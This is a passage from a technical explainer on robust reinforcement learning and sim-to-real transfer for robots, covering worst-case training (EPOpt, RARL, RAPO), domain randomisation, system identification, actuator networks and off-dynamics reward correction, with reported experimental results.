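Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Grand-Clément's proof uses the problem of deciding whether a map of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. A traveller moves at random along the roads and earns 1 whenever they are in their home town, while an adversary sets the probabilities to keep them away. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads into it, so the adversary can't choose them independently for each town. With $n$ towns, the worst-case return is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when the round trip exists, so a fast way to compute worst-case returns would also solve the road problem quickly. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision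 Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) investigates which uncertainty sets a Bellman equation can handle, and the 2026 notes show that requiring the equation to work for all rewards implies rectangularity.

The standard framework also undervalues learning during an episode. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two buttons leads to a reward, and a hidden setting determines which. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy without memory presses at random and guarantees 24.9. A policy that remembers the result of its first press guarantees 49.3. But if the uncertainty set also includes every mixture of the two settings, the guarantee falls back to 24.9, because each button might work half the time, leaving nothing to learn. When a rectangular set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, some policy without memory always achieves the best guarantee.

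### What caution costs

Suppose a hard push earns 10 on a high-friction table and 0 on a low-friction one, where the puck flies off. Guiding the puck slowly earns 4 on both. If $q$ is the probability of low friction, the hard push earns $10(1-q)$ on average, so an agent that maximises its average return pushes hard whenever $q$ is below 0.6. An agent that maximises its return on the worst table guides the puck slowly, whatever $q$ is.

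| Probability of low friction | Average from hard push | Average-case choice | Worst-case choice | Average return given up by worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | push | guide | 5 |
| 0.3 | 7 | push | guide | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | push | guide | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | either | guide | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | guide | guide | 0 |

When $q$ is known, the worst-case choice never earns more on average than the average-case choice. Its advantages are that it always earns at least 4 and doesn't depend on an estimate of $q$. If engineers believe $q$ is 0.1 but it is actually 0.9, the average-case agent pushes hard and earns 1 on average, while the worst-case agent earns 4.

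A robust agent's caution depends on its uncertainty set. If engineers are uncertain only about $q$ and are sure it is at most 0.3, the hard push has a worst-case average of 7, so the robust agent chooses it too.

### Training on the worst simulators

The exact equation and its uncertainty set are hard to apply to a robot with continuous states and a neural network policy. EPOpt uses a simpler approximation that draws many simulators at random, as domain randomisation does, but trains only on the episodes with the lowest returns. It aims to maximise the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. At $\epsilon = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. In the example above, an agent with this objective pushes hard only if $q$ is below $0.6\,\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the chance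 of low friction must be under 6%.

In each round of training, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew 240 simulated hoppers with different torso masses, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and ran one episode on each. TRPO then updated the policy using only the worst 10% of episodes. Learning was unstable if they discarded the good episodes from the start, so they used all of them for the first 100 rounds and the worst 10% for the next 100. They then tested the policies on a grid of physical parameters:

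| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average simulator | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Random simulators, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Random simulators, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Random simulators, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

A return above about 2,500 means the hopper kept going without falling. Training on random simulators produced all of the gain in the mean. Focusing on the worst 10% then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing the focus to the worst 5% lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely raised the 5th percentile, so some combinations of parameters remained too hard for any of these policies.

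EPOpt also helped with a parameter that Rajeswaran and colleagues held fixed during training. When every training hopper had a torso mass of 6 and only the other three parameters varied, the policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied.

### Training against a learned opponent

Someone still has to list the parameters that EPOpt varies. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid this by treating any error in the dynamics as an extra force. Unexpected friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact. Their method, RARL, trains a second policy that applies such forces to the robot and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The two policies take turns learning, each for some iterations while the other stays fixed.

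The adversary pushes with limited strength on chosen points, which are the torso and both feet for HalfCheetah and the foot for the hopper. On the hopper, it learned to counteract gravity and reduce friction while the foot was on the ground, much as a slippery floor would.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and compared them with plain TRPO. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 to TRPO's 5,093 on HalfCheetah, and 5,854 to 5,418 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. On the hopper and a simulated swimmer, it scored about 1% less than TRPO. RARL policies also kept more of their return when the torso mass or floor friction changed, although neither had varied in training. In these tests, training against an opponent barely reduced performance on any undisturbed task, and it may even have helped the robot find a better gait.

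Later work found the method harder to use. Pinto and colleagues had warned that an adversary that is too strong always wins, so the robot learns nothing. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), RARL controllers for a car did poorly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary was too strong. Controllers did better when the adversary also had a cooperative reward and training averaged over past strategies. With finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium between the two players exists, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that it is typically hard to find because neither player faces a smooth, single-peaked optimisation problem.

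### Results in 2026

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine the two approaches in a method called RAPO. It samples simulators more often if the current policy does badly in them, and it also exaggerates the probability of bad outcomes within each simulator. For the second part they use an exact formula. If $\hat p$ is the simulator's distribution over next states and the adversary may depart from it by at most $\delta$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions), the worst-case value is

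$$\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|\hat p)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_p[V] = \max_{\eta \ge 0}\Bigl\{-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\bigl[e^{-\eta V}\bigr] - \tfrac{\delta}{\eta}\Bigr\}$$

This replaces a search over all distributions with a search for one number, $\eta$, which a small network learns to predict. To get the worst distribution, the adversary multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^{-\eta V}$ and rescales, which makes bad outcomes more likely but not certain. For the hard push with $q = 0.1$, setting $\eta = 0.1$ raises the probability of low friction from 10% to 23% and lowers the expected return from 9 to 7.7.

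A harder test used a simulated drone that had to carry a load on a cable along a looping path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test outside this range doubled both maximums and the random disturbances.

| Method | Crashes outside training range | Error outside (cm) | Error inside (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
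| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO was almost as accurate as PPO inside the training range and much better outside it. The older worst-case methods, RARL and EPOpt, did less well. Both crashed more often than plain domain randomisation and were less accurate inside the training range, so preparing for bad cases is not enough by itself to make a policy safer. Kim and Sreenath also found RARL unstable and EPOpt conservative on Walker2d, while RAPO kept high returns when mass, inertia, friction or motor strength was 0.5 or 1.5 times its normal value.

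The crash rates are rough because they are based on 20 flights, and zero crashes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Rates of 12% and 16% can't come from a single set of 20 flights, so the paper's description must be incomplete. The position errors leave out flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate than they were. RAPO also needs more computation per training step than PPO.

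These experiments with EPOpt, RARL and RAPO all took place in simulators, where the researchers chose both the training conditions and the changes to test. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, He and Xu (2026) judge that worst-case training helps when the target is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly. Most of the successes on physical robots in their survey came from randomised simulators, more accurate simulators and policies that adapt during use.

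## Does training on randomised simulators carry a policy to a real machine?

In domain randomisation, an agent trains on many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, in the hope that the real machine will behave like one more of them. EPOpt, in the previous section, drew its simulators this way and then trained on the worst episodes. Ordinary domain randomisation uses every episode, so it looks for the policy with the best average return over the contexts:

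$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,T_c}\bigl[\textstyle\sum_t r_t\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The engineer chooses the distribution $p(c)$. The idea of randomising a simulator dates back to at least 1997. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi proposed that year to completely randomise every aspect of the simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomise every aspect that does.

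### Random textures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to camera images. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from one webcam picture. The training was supervised, since the simulator supplies the correct coordinates with every image. For each simulated image, they randomly chose the lights, the textures of the table, floor, robot and objects, and a camera position within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, and added up to ten distractor objects. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, and were not meant to look realistic.

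On 480 real photographs the network was off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped sharply when the images used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Training without distractors raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Adding random noise to the pixels made almost no difference.

A robot then used the network's coordinates to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Standard motion-planning software controlled the arm, so this experiment shows that perception can transfer but does not test whether a learned policy can.

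### Random physics

Peng and colleagues tested a policy, with the puck-pushing arm from the first section. Their training loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a target and a value for each of the 95 simulator parameters.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in that simulator and store the result.
3. Take a batch of stored episodes and update a value network, which receives the true parameters as an input.
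4. Use the value network to update the policy, which does not receive them.

The value network can use the simulator's parameters because it is needed only during training, when they are known. Training took about 100 million steps, or eight hours on 100 processor cores.

On the real arm, a policy with a memory network succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A policy that saw only the current state succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one that also saw the last eight states and actions succeeded in 70% of 20. The policy trained without randomisation never succeeded, so luck cannot explain the benefit of randomisation. With so few trials, though, the memory network's advantage over the other two randomised policies could be partly luck.

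Feedback helps in this task partly because a single fixed push works over only a narrow range of friction. Under simple sliding friction, the distance a puck travels after a given push is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient. Suppose the target is 30 cm away and the puck may stop up to 7 cm short or long. One fixed push then works across a range of friction only if the highest value is at most 37/23, or about 1.6, times the lowest. Peng and colleagues drew friction evenly on a logarithmic scale from a range whose highest value is 50 times its lowest, so a fixed push could succeed on at most 12% of their tables. A policy without memory can still do well by observing where the puck has stopped and pushing again.

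Peng and colleagues also trained policies with one quantity held fixed, and tested them on the real arm:

| Held fixed in training | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| Mass of the arm's links | 64% |
| Friction of the puck | 48% |
| Delay between actions | 29% |
| Sensor noise (none added) | 25% |

The two largest losses came from delay and sensor noise, which an engineer thinking about the physics of pushing might easily leave out. But the policy still succeeded in 91% of trials when the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, a change that nobody had simulated.

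### Ranges that grow during training

Peng and colleagues set their ranges by hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this step at OpenAI. Their method, *automatic domain randomisation* (ADR), begins with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width. Part of the computing effort goes into ordinary training on simulators from the current ranges. The rest goes into deciding whether to widen them:

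1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper end of its range.
2. Draw the other parameters from their own ranges, run the policy and record how often it succeeds.
3. After enough runs at that end, compute the average. If it is above a high threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

Akkaya and colleagues wanted simulators so varied that a network with memory could not memorise a solution for each one and would have to adapt as it went along. They randomised friction, the size and mass of the cube, gravity, motor delays, sensor noise, and the lighting and materials in the rendered images. They also used small networks with random weights to disturb the robot hand, as a stand-in for effects that nobody had modelled. The ranges widened only as fast as the policy learned to handle them. By the end, gravity ranged from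 6 to 14 m/s², although its true value is 9.8.

Standard software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy had to carry out the turns with one hand. A full scramble took 43 moves, of which 26 were turns of a face and 17 were flips of the whole cube. Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials per policy. Cameras always tracked the cube's position, while the angles of its faces came either from sensors inside the cube or from the cameras:

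| Training | Face angles from | Average moves | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | sensors | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, best policy | sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate for a full scramble comes from two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. The months of training gave the policy roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The last two ADR policies had randomisation ranges of almost the same width, so the increase from 17.8 to 26.8 moves must come from something else, such as longer training or chance.

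The comparison is cleaner on an easier task, in which the robot hand had to turn a plain block to one orientation after another, up to 50 times. After equal training time with the same network and settings, the policy trained with manually set randomisation ranges averaged 2.7 successes on the real hand, and the ADR policy averaged 13.3. In simulation they were about equal, at 42.5 and 40.5. The ADR ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide, by geometric mean.

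Randomised images were just as important for training the vision network. Without them, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° on real pictures. With them, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

### What theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove bounds on the *sim-to-real gap*, which they define as the highest return any policy could achieve on the real machine minus the return there of the policy trained on randomised simulators. They assume that the real machine behaves exactly like one of $M$ simulators, and that training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return across all $M$.

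The central step of the proof compares the randomised policy with one that first tests its surroundings, works out which simulator it is in and then acts accordingly. If this second policy's return is within $C$ of the best possible in every simulator, the randomised policy's shortfall is at most $C$ on average, because its average return is at least as high. Its shortfalls over all $M$ simulators therefore add up to at most $MC$. Because no shortfall can be negative, the gap is at most $MC$ even if the whole shortfall falls on the simulator that matches the real machine.

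It remains to find a value for $C$. If any two simulators differ clearly in the effect of at least one action, the testing policy can tell them apart quickly, and the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of the episode length $H$. Without that assumption, Chen and colleagues obtain

$$\text{Gap} = O\Bigl(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\Bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the *diameter*, the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other under the quickest policy for that pair. The total loss grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. A policy without memory has no such guarantee, because it can't identify its simulator and its loss per step may stay the same.

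These conditions are far from those in practice. With ten simulators, a diameter of ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant factor of 1, the bound drops below the largest possible loss only after about 1.7 million steps, whereas an episode on Peng and colleagues' real arm lasted 200 steps. A finite diameter also means that every mistake is reversible, which is false for a hand that can drop its cube. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the loss can be proportional to $H$. Xu and Tran (2026) note in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* that the known bounds require at least a finite set of actions, while a motor's voltage varies continuously.

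If the parameters vary continuously, there are infinitely many simulators, and the probability of drawing one close to the real machine takes the place of $1/M$. This probability can be tiny. For example, if "close" means that each of 95 independent parameters lies in a particular half of its range, fewer than one draw in $10^{28}$ is close. The arm's success must therefore depend on something the theorem leaves out, presumably that many of the 95 parameters hardly affect how the arm should push.

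### Too narrow or too wide

The theoretical guarantee applies only if the randomisation ranges include the real machine. But if the ranges are wider than necessary, simulators that resemble the real machine come up less often in training, so the policy's performance in them counts for less.

Akkaya and colleagues ran into both problems. After modifying the hand, they reran an older block-turning policy that had been trained with manually tuned ranges. Its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, probably because the ranges no longer suited the hardware. They also trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges of four widths. Training took longer with wider ranges, and they suspect that wide enough ranges would make a hard task impossible to learn, because the policy would almost never earn a reward. Growing the ranges gradually avoided much of this slowdown.

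An engineer can also save effort by checking which parameters need to be randomised. Xu and Tran controlled a real cart with a pendulum hinged to it. Their policy for balancing the pendulum upright worked on the hardware without any randomisation, because their simulator was accurate enough. Their first policy for swinging the pendulum up worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor between −10 and +10 volts in under 0.05 seconds and broke a plastic wheel within two seconds. They then used a sensitivity analysis to choose which parameters to randomise, widened the ranges gradually, and added a filter to smooth the voltage. The new policy swung the pendulum up in all their experiments. Randomisation alone does not explain this improvement, because the filter directly reduced the rapid voltage changes that had broken the wheel.

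Recordings from the real machine offer another way to set the ranges. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse methods that fit the distribution of parameters to a fixed set of recorded transitions $\mathcal{D}$ before training begins:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \log \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\bigl[T_c(s' \mid s,a)\bigr]$$

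The best distribution is the one under which the recorded transitions are most probable. They prove that if $p$ is Gaussian, its mean converges to the true parameters and its spread to zero as the data grows. The proof assumes that the real machine is one of the simulators, that the transitions are independent samples, that every recorded transition has some minimum probability under every candidate distribution, and that only the true parameters can reproduce the real dynamics. Under these ideal conditions, offline domain randomisation becomes system identification.

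A spread can remain if the simulator is wrong. Suppose that for a certain push it predicts a sliding distance $c$ with random noise of 1 cm (one standard deviation), and that the engineer fits $c$ to many real pushes. If the real distances also vary by 1 cm, the best spread for $c$ is zero. If they vary by 2 cm because the table is uneven, the best spread is $\sqrt{2^2 - 1^2}$, or about 1.7 cm, which makes up for the missing variation. But each training simulator would then keep one value of $c$ for a whole episode, while the unevenness of the real table changes the distance from push to push. The theorems don't cover this case. They also concern the fitted parameters in the limit of unlimited data, so an engineer can't use them to work out how many recordings to make or how well the resulting policy will perform.

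A language model can also propose the ranges. DrEureka, a 2024 system by Ma and colleagues, uses one to write both the reward function and the randomisation settings. He and Xu report that its designs match those of human engineers, and that it taught a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no hand-tuned solution for comparison. Because the model also writes the reward, the match doesn't show how good its ranges are on their own. He and Xu consider it an open question whether one could trust a language model with choices that affect safety.

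### Measure first, or randomise more?

Time on a real robot is expensive, and randomising a simulator uses none of it. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) tested whether careful measurement of the real machine is still worthwhile, using a pendulum that the agent must swing up. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for the real machine. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the initial guess was 1.0 for both.

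They recorded 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 runs of the hidden system under random torques, with noise on the measured speed, and chose the mass and length that best predicted the recordings. They then trained a policy either at this estimate or in a band of up to ±50% around it. With ten repetitions of each combination, this made 250 training runs. Returns are negative, and higher is better:

| Recorded runs | Training parameters | Average return |
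|---|---|---|
| 0 | initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | guess ± 20% (best band) | −717 |
| 0 | full plausible range, including the truth | −749 |
| 5 | estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | estimate only | −337 |

Ten recorded runs closed nearly all of the gap. With any data, randomising around the estimate made the policy worse, and a band of ±50% lowered its score by 165 to 198 points. Without data, randomisation barely helped, even when the range included the true values. The pattern was similar at other noise levels and for other hidden pendulums, except that a wide band helped significantly when the initial error was largest and there was no data.

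The experiment favours measurement in several ways, most of which Rizvi and Tomar point out. Only two parameters were unknown, and the right values would have made the simulator perfect. On a real robot, gears have play and motors respond late, and no choice of mass and length can reproduce that. The policies trained on wide ranges may also have needed more than the 75,000 training steps that all policies received. Rizvi and Tomar also describe no memory in their policies, although Chen and colleagues' guarantee depends on it. They advise measuring what one can and randomising what remains uncertain.

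### Legged robots and humanoids

Researchers working on walking robots had already reached the same conclusion. According to He and Xu, Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomising the physics was not enough to transfer a gait to a four-legged robot. They first had to improve their model of the robot's motors, and then they randomised what was still uncertain.

Simulators that run on graphics processors later made it much faster to train under varied conditions. In 2022 Rudin and colleagues trained controllers for ANYmal, another four-legged robot, on thousands of simulated copies at once. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground, and the controllers worked on the real robot. In 2024 Radosavovic and colleagues used randomised simulators to train a network that controls the humanoid Digit based on recent observations and actions. The real Digit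 walked outdoors without further training.

Researchers can also randomise the robot's body. Ai and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies on about a thousand generated bodies, and the policies then controlled two real robots they had not been trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree H1. Generalisation improved as they added training bodies. He and Xu caution that almost all of the tests were in simulation and that the real robots used the same convention for motor commands as the simulated ones.

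He and Xu's survey covers work up to November 2026. The humanoids in it can follow a person's movements with the whole body, and a single controller can combine several ways of commanding the robot. But the most agile systems often supplement randomisation with corrections learned from real motion, or with policies that infer the physics as the robot moves. He and Xu note that measuring what each method contributes would take matched comparisons, so it is unknown how much of the success is due to randomisation.

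### Cloth and touch

Results with cloth are less consistent. A towel can take countless shapes, most of them partly hidden from the camera, and its stiffness and internal friction are hard to see or measure. Matas and colleagues (2018) randomised both the images and the physics of simulated cloth, then ran the policy on a real arm without further training. He and Xu report that it succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only about 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging the cloth.

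Other researchers did better by transferring something else. Seita and colleagues (2020) randomised only the images and trained a policy to imitate a simple program that knows the simulated fabric's exact shape and pulls its corners. In 180 trials on a real robot, the versions with colour and depth cameras spread the fabric over 83 to 95% of the target area. Ha and Song (2022) taught a robot to fling cloth open and continued training on the real machine, where it did more than four times as well as a method with slow movements. He and Xu conclude that more randomisation has narrowed the gap between simulation and reality the least. This conclusion is tentative because, as they warn, the cloth studies used different tasks and measures and do not support a ranking.

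There is even less evidence for touch. Contact forces change abruptly and depend on tiny surface details that robot simulators leave out, so varying the simulator's parameters may never produce the right forces. He and Xu therefore expect randomisation to transfer touch less reliably than vision, but they found no controlled study that tests this.

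## How can data from the real system correct the simulator?

Measurements from the real system can reduce a simulator's errors, whereas randomisation leaves them in place and trains the policy to tolerate them. The oldest way to do this is *system identification*, which uses the measurements to estimate the simulator's parameters.

### Fitting the parameters

Adalibieke, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDexTrack*, used system identification for an arm and hand with 22 joints. A simulated joint behaves like a damped spring that pulls towards the commanded angle:

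$$I\,\ddot q = k\,(q_{\text{cmd}} - q) - d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $I$ its inertia, $k$ its stiffness and $d$ its damping. The procedure for finding $k$ and $d$ has three steps:

1. Command each real joint to follow sine waves of several frequencies and amplitudes, and record its angle.
2. Send the same commands to the simulated joint.
3. Adjust $k$ and $d$ to minimise the sum of squared differences between the simulated and recorded angles.

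The third step used CMA-ES, an optimiser that samples random parameter values and shifts its search towards those that fit best. It needs no formula for how the simulator's output depends on the parameters.

The range of frequencies in the recorded motions matters, because a joint's response to slow commands depends on little more than the ratio of damping to stiffness. Suppose one joint has stiffness 4 N m/rad and damping 0.2 N m s/rad, another has twice as much of each, and both have inertia 0.01 kg m². If the commanded angle oscillates once every three seconds, the two joints' angles differ by at most 0.6% of the commanded amplitude. At three oscillations per second, they differ by up to 43%. An engineer who recorded only slow motions could choose the wrong stiffness and damping for the simulator and not notice until a policy moved the joint quickly.

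After the fit, the simulated curves closely matched the measured ones. Adalibieke and colleagues then randomised the robot's parameters by only 10% either way. They randomised the mass and friction of the objects it handled by 30%, because the recordings contain no information about the objects.

Fitting the simulator once, before training, relies on the recorded motions resembling what the policy will later do. SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues published in 2019, collects more data from the real robot. According to He and Xu, it adapts the distribution of simulator parameters until simulated runs match real ones, without needing to measure reward on the real robot. A method by Muratore and colleagues instead tunes the distribution to raise the return in real trials.

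### When no setting is right

These methods work if some setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the real machine's behaviour. If the simulator leaves out a physical effect, fitting finds the setting that best compensates for it on the recorded motions, but that setting may fail on other motions.

If the real version of the first joint above, with stiffness 4 and damping 0.2, also responds 0.02 seconds late, a simulator without delays can imitate its slow motions with an error of only about 0.5% by raising the damping to 0.28. But at three swings per second, the real joint still moves through the full commanded amplitude, while the simulated one covers 76% of it. When a robot is trying to balance, damping calms oscillations, while a delay can cause them because the robot corrects errors that have already changed. A policy trained in the fitted simulator could therefore be far too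 aggressive for the real machine.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, met this problem with Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. They took one apart, weighed and measured the pieces, and entered the results in the simulator. The real robot still fell over immediately. The simulated motors followed commands too perfectly, whereas a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. The simulator also had no delays, whereas on the robot 15 to 19 milliseconds passed before the effect of a command appeared in the policy's observations. Tan and colleagues replaced the motor model and delayed the simulated observations by the measured amount.

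Tan and colleagues tested whether randomisation could have replaced the improvements to the simulator. They trained 100 controllers to trot in the original simulator, 100 in the original simulator with random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons, and 100 in the improved simulator with the same pushes. They then ran the best three from each group on the real robot, three times each. All nine did well in simulation, but only those trained in the improved simulator did well on the robot. Without either the motor model or the delay, the controllers failed. Tan and colleagues did not report the same comparison with random masses and frictions instead of pushes, although they found in other tests that the two kinds of randomisation had similar effects.

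Randomisation still helped after the simulator was improved, and so did giving the policy less information. Controllers given the motor angles as well as the body's tilt did better in simulation but worse on the robot, probably because the real readings differed from any in training. With randomisation and only the four tilt measurements, the robot stayed upright and covered more than three metres in all nine real runs.

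### Learning how the motors behave

Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, so a fairly simple formula describes them. In ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, each motor drives the leg through a spring, and an earlier hand-built model of the mechanism had nearly a hundred parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced this part of the simulator with a neural network and kept ordinary physics for the rigid body and its contact with the ground.

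Their *actuator network* predicts a joint's torque from the joint's velocity and the gap between its commanded and actual angles, using current values and those from 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The history lets the network account for delays and for internal states that no sensor measures. To collect training data, the robot moved its feet in sine waves for less than four minutes while someone disturbed it by hand. Recording its 12 identical joints 400 times a second gave more than a million samples.

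On held-out recordings, the network's average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumes an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly. On motions produced by the trained walking policy, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 respectively.

Policies trained with the ideal motor, or with a hand-built model that the team had tuned for more than a week, could not take a single step without falling. Policies trained with the network got ANYmal to 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its previous record, and learned to get up after a fall. They kept working for over three months, even after engineers fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff. Randomisation may explain part of this tolerance, because Hwangbo and colleagues also trained on 30 versions of the body with different masses and joint positions.

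Actuator networks are still in use. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports that its developers had significant trouble transferring a walking policy to the four-legged Unitree Go1 before they added one.

### Correcting the commands

An actuator network needs torque measurements, which many robots don't provide. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, found a way to learn a correction from recorded motion alone. They worked with the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall, and wanted it to copy athletes' jumps and kicks. The procedure is:

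1. Train policies in simulation to imitate human movements taken from video.
2. Run them on the real robot and record its states $s$ and commands $a$.
3. Put the simulated robot in a recorded state and send it the recorded command plus a correction $\pi^\Delta(s,a)$. Train the correction network by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the next simulated state is to the recorded one and the smaller the correction.
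4. Freeze this network and continue training the original policies in the corrected simulator, $s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\bigl(s_t,\, a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$.
5. Remove the correction and run the new policies on the robot.

The correction is turned off on the real robot because it would duplicate a weakness the robot already has. Suppose the real ankle delivers only 80% of the push that the policy commands, while the simulated ankle delivers all of it. The correction turns a command of 10 into 8, so the simulated ankle becomes as weak as the real one. In further training, the policy learns to command 12.5 when it needs 10. The real ankle reduces that command to 10 by itself, and leaving the correction on would reduce it again, to 8.

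Gao and colleagues first tested ASAP between simulators, training in IsaacGym and treating two others as the real world. The table shows errors in body position in millimetres. The replay column measures how far IsaacGym diverged from IsaacSim after one second of identical commands, and the other two columns show how well the final policies followed difficult movements.

| Correction to the training simulator | Replay error | Tracking error in IsaacSim | Tracking error in Genesis |
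|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 148 | 175 |
| Fitted parameters | 77.6 | 165 | 186 |
| Learned correction to the next state | 68.1 | 137 | 190 |
| ASAP | 37.9 | 129 | 129 |

Fitting masses, the centre of mass and joint gains barely improved the replay, and it made the policies worse than no correction. The simulators may differ in ways that these parameters can't express, though the fit searched only a coarse set of values and a finer search might have done better. A network that corrected the next state directly overfitted, and its errors accumulated. With it, the robot completed only two thirds of the difficult movements in IsaacSim, compared with all of them under ASAP. Correcting the command may be safer because the simulator's physics still determines the next state.

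Direct corrections to the dynamics can work on simpler machines. He and Xu report that in 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues combined training in simulation with corrections learned from real flights to produce a racing drone that beat human world champions.

On the real humanoid, ASAP lowered the average position error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm (18%) for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm (30%) for a balancing movement that was not in the correction network's training data. The only comparison on these two movements was with the uncorrected policy, so it is unknown how well fitting the simulator's parameters instead would have worked on the robot.

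Collecting enough data was also difficult. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, but the movements overheated the motors and two robots broke. Gao and colleagues settled for 100 clips and corrected only the ankles, whose linkage is especially hard to model. The method cannot correct some errors even with unlimited data. For instance, no motor command can change the path of a robot's centre of mass while it is in the air, so correcting the commands cannot make up for air resistance missing from the simulator.

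### Changing the reward instead

A simulator with known errors can still be useful if the agent avoids relying on them. In *off-dynamics reinforcement learning*, the simulator stays as it is and the reward changes. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, call their version DARC. It adds a term to the reward for every simulated step:

$$\Delta r(s,a,s') = \log T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a) - \log T_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)$$

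The term comes from asking the agent's simulated episodes to resemble good episodes in reality. Take as the ideal a distribution in which an episode's probability is proportional to its probability under the real dynamics times the exponential of its return. The policy running in the simulator produces another distribution. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal is the same as maximising

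$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,T_{\text{sim}}}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr) + \Delta r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$, the entropy, rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

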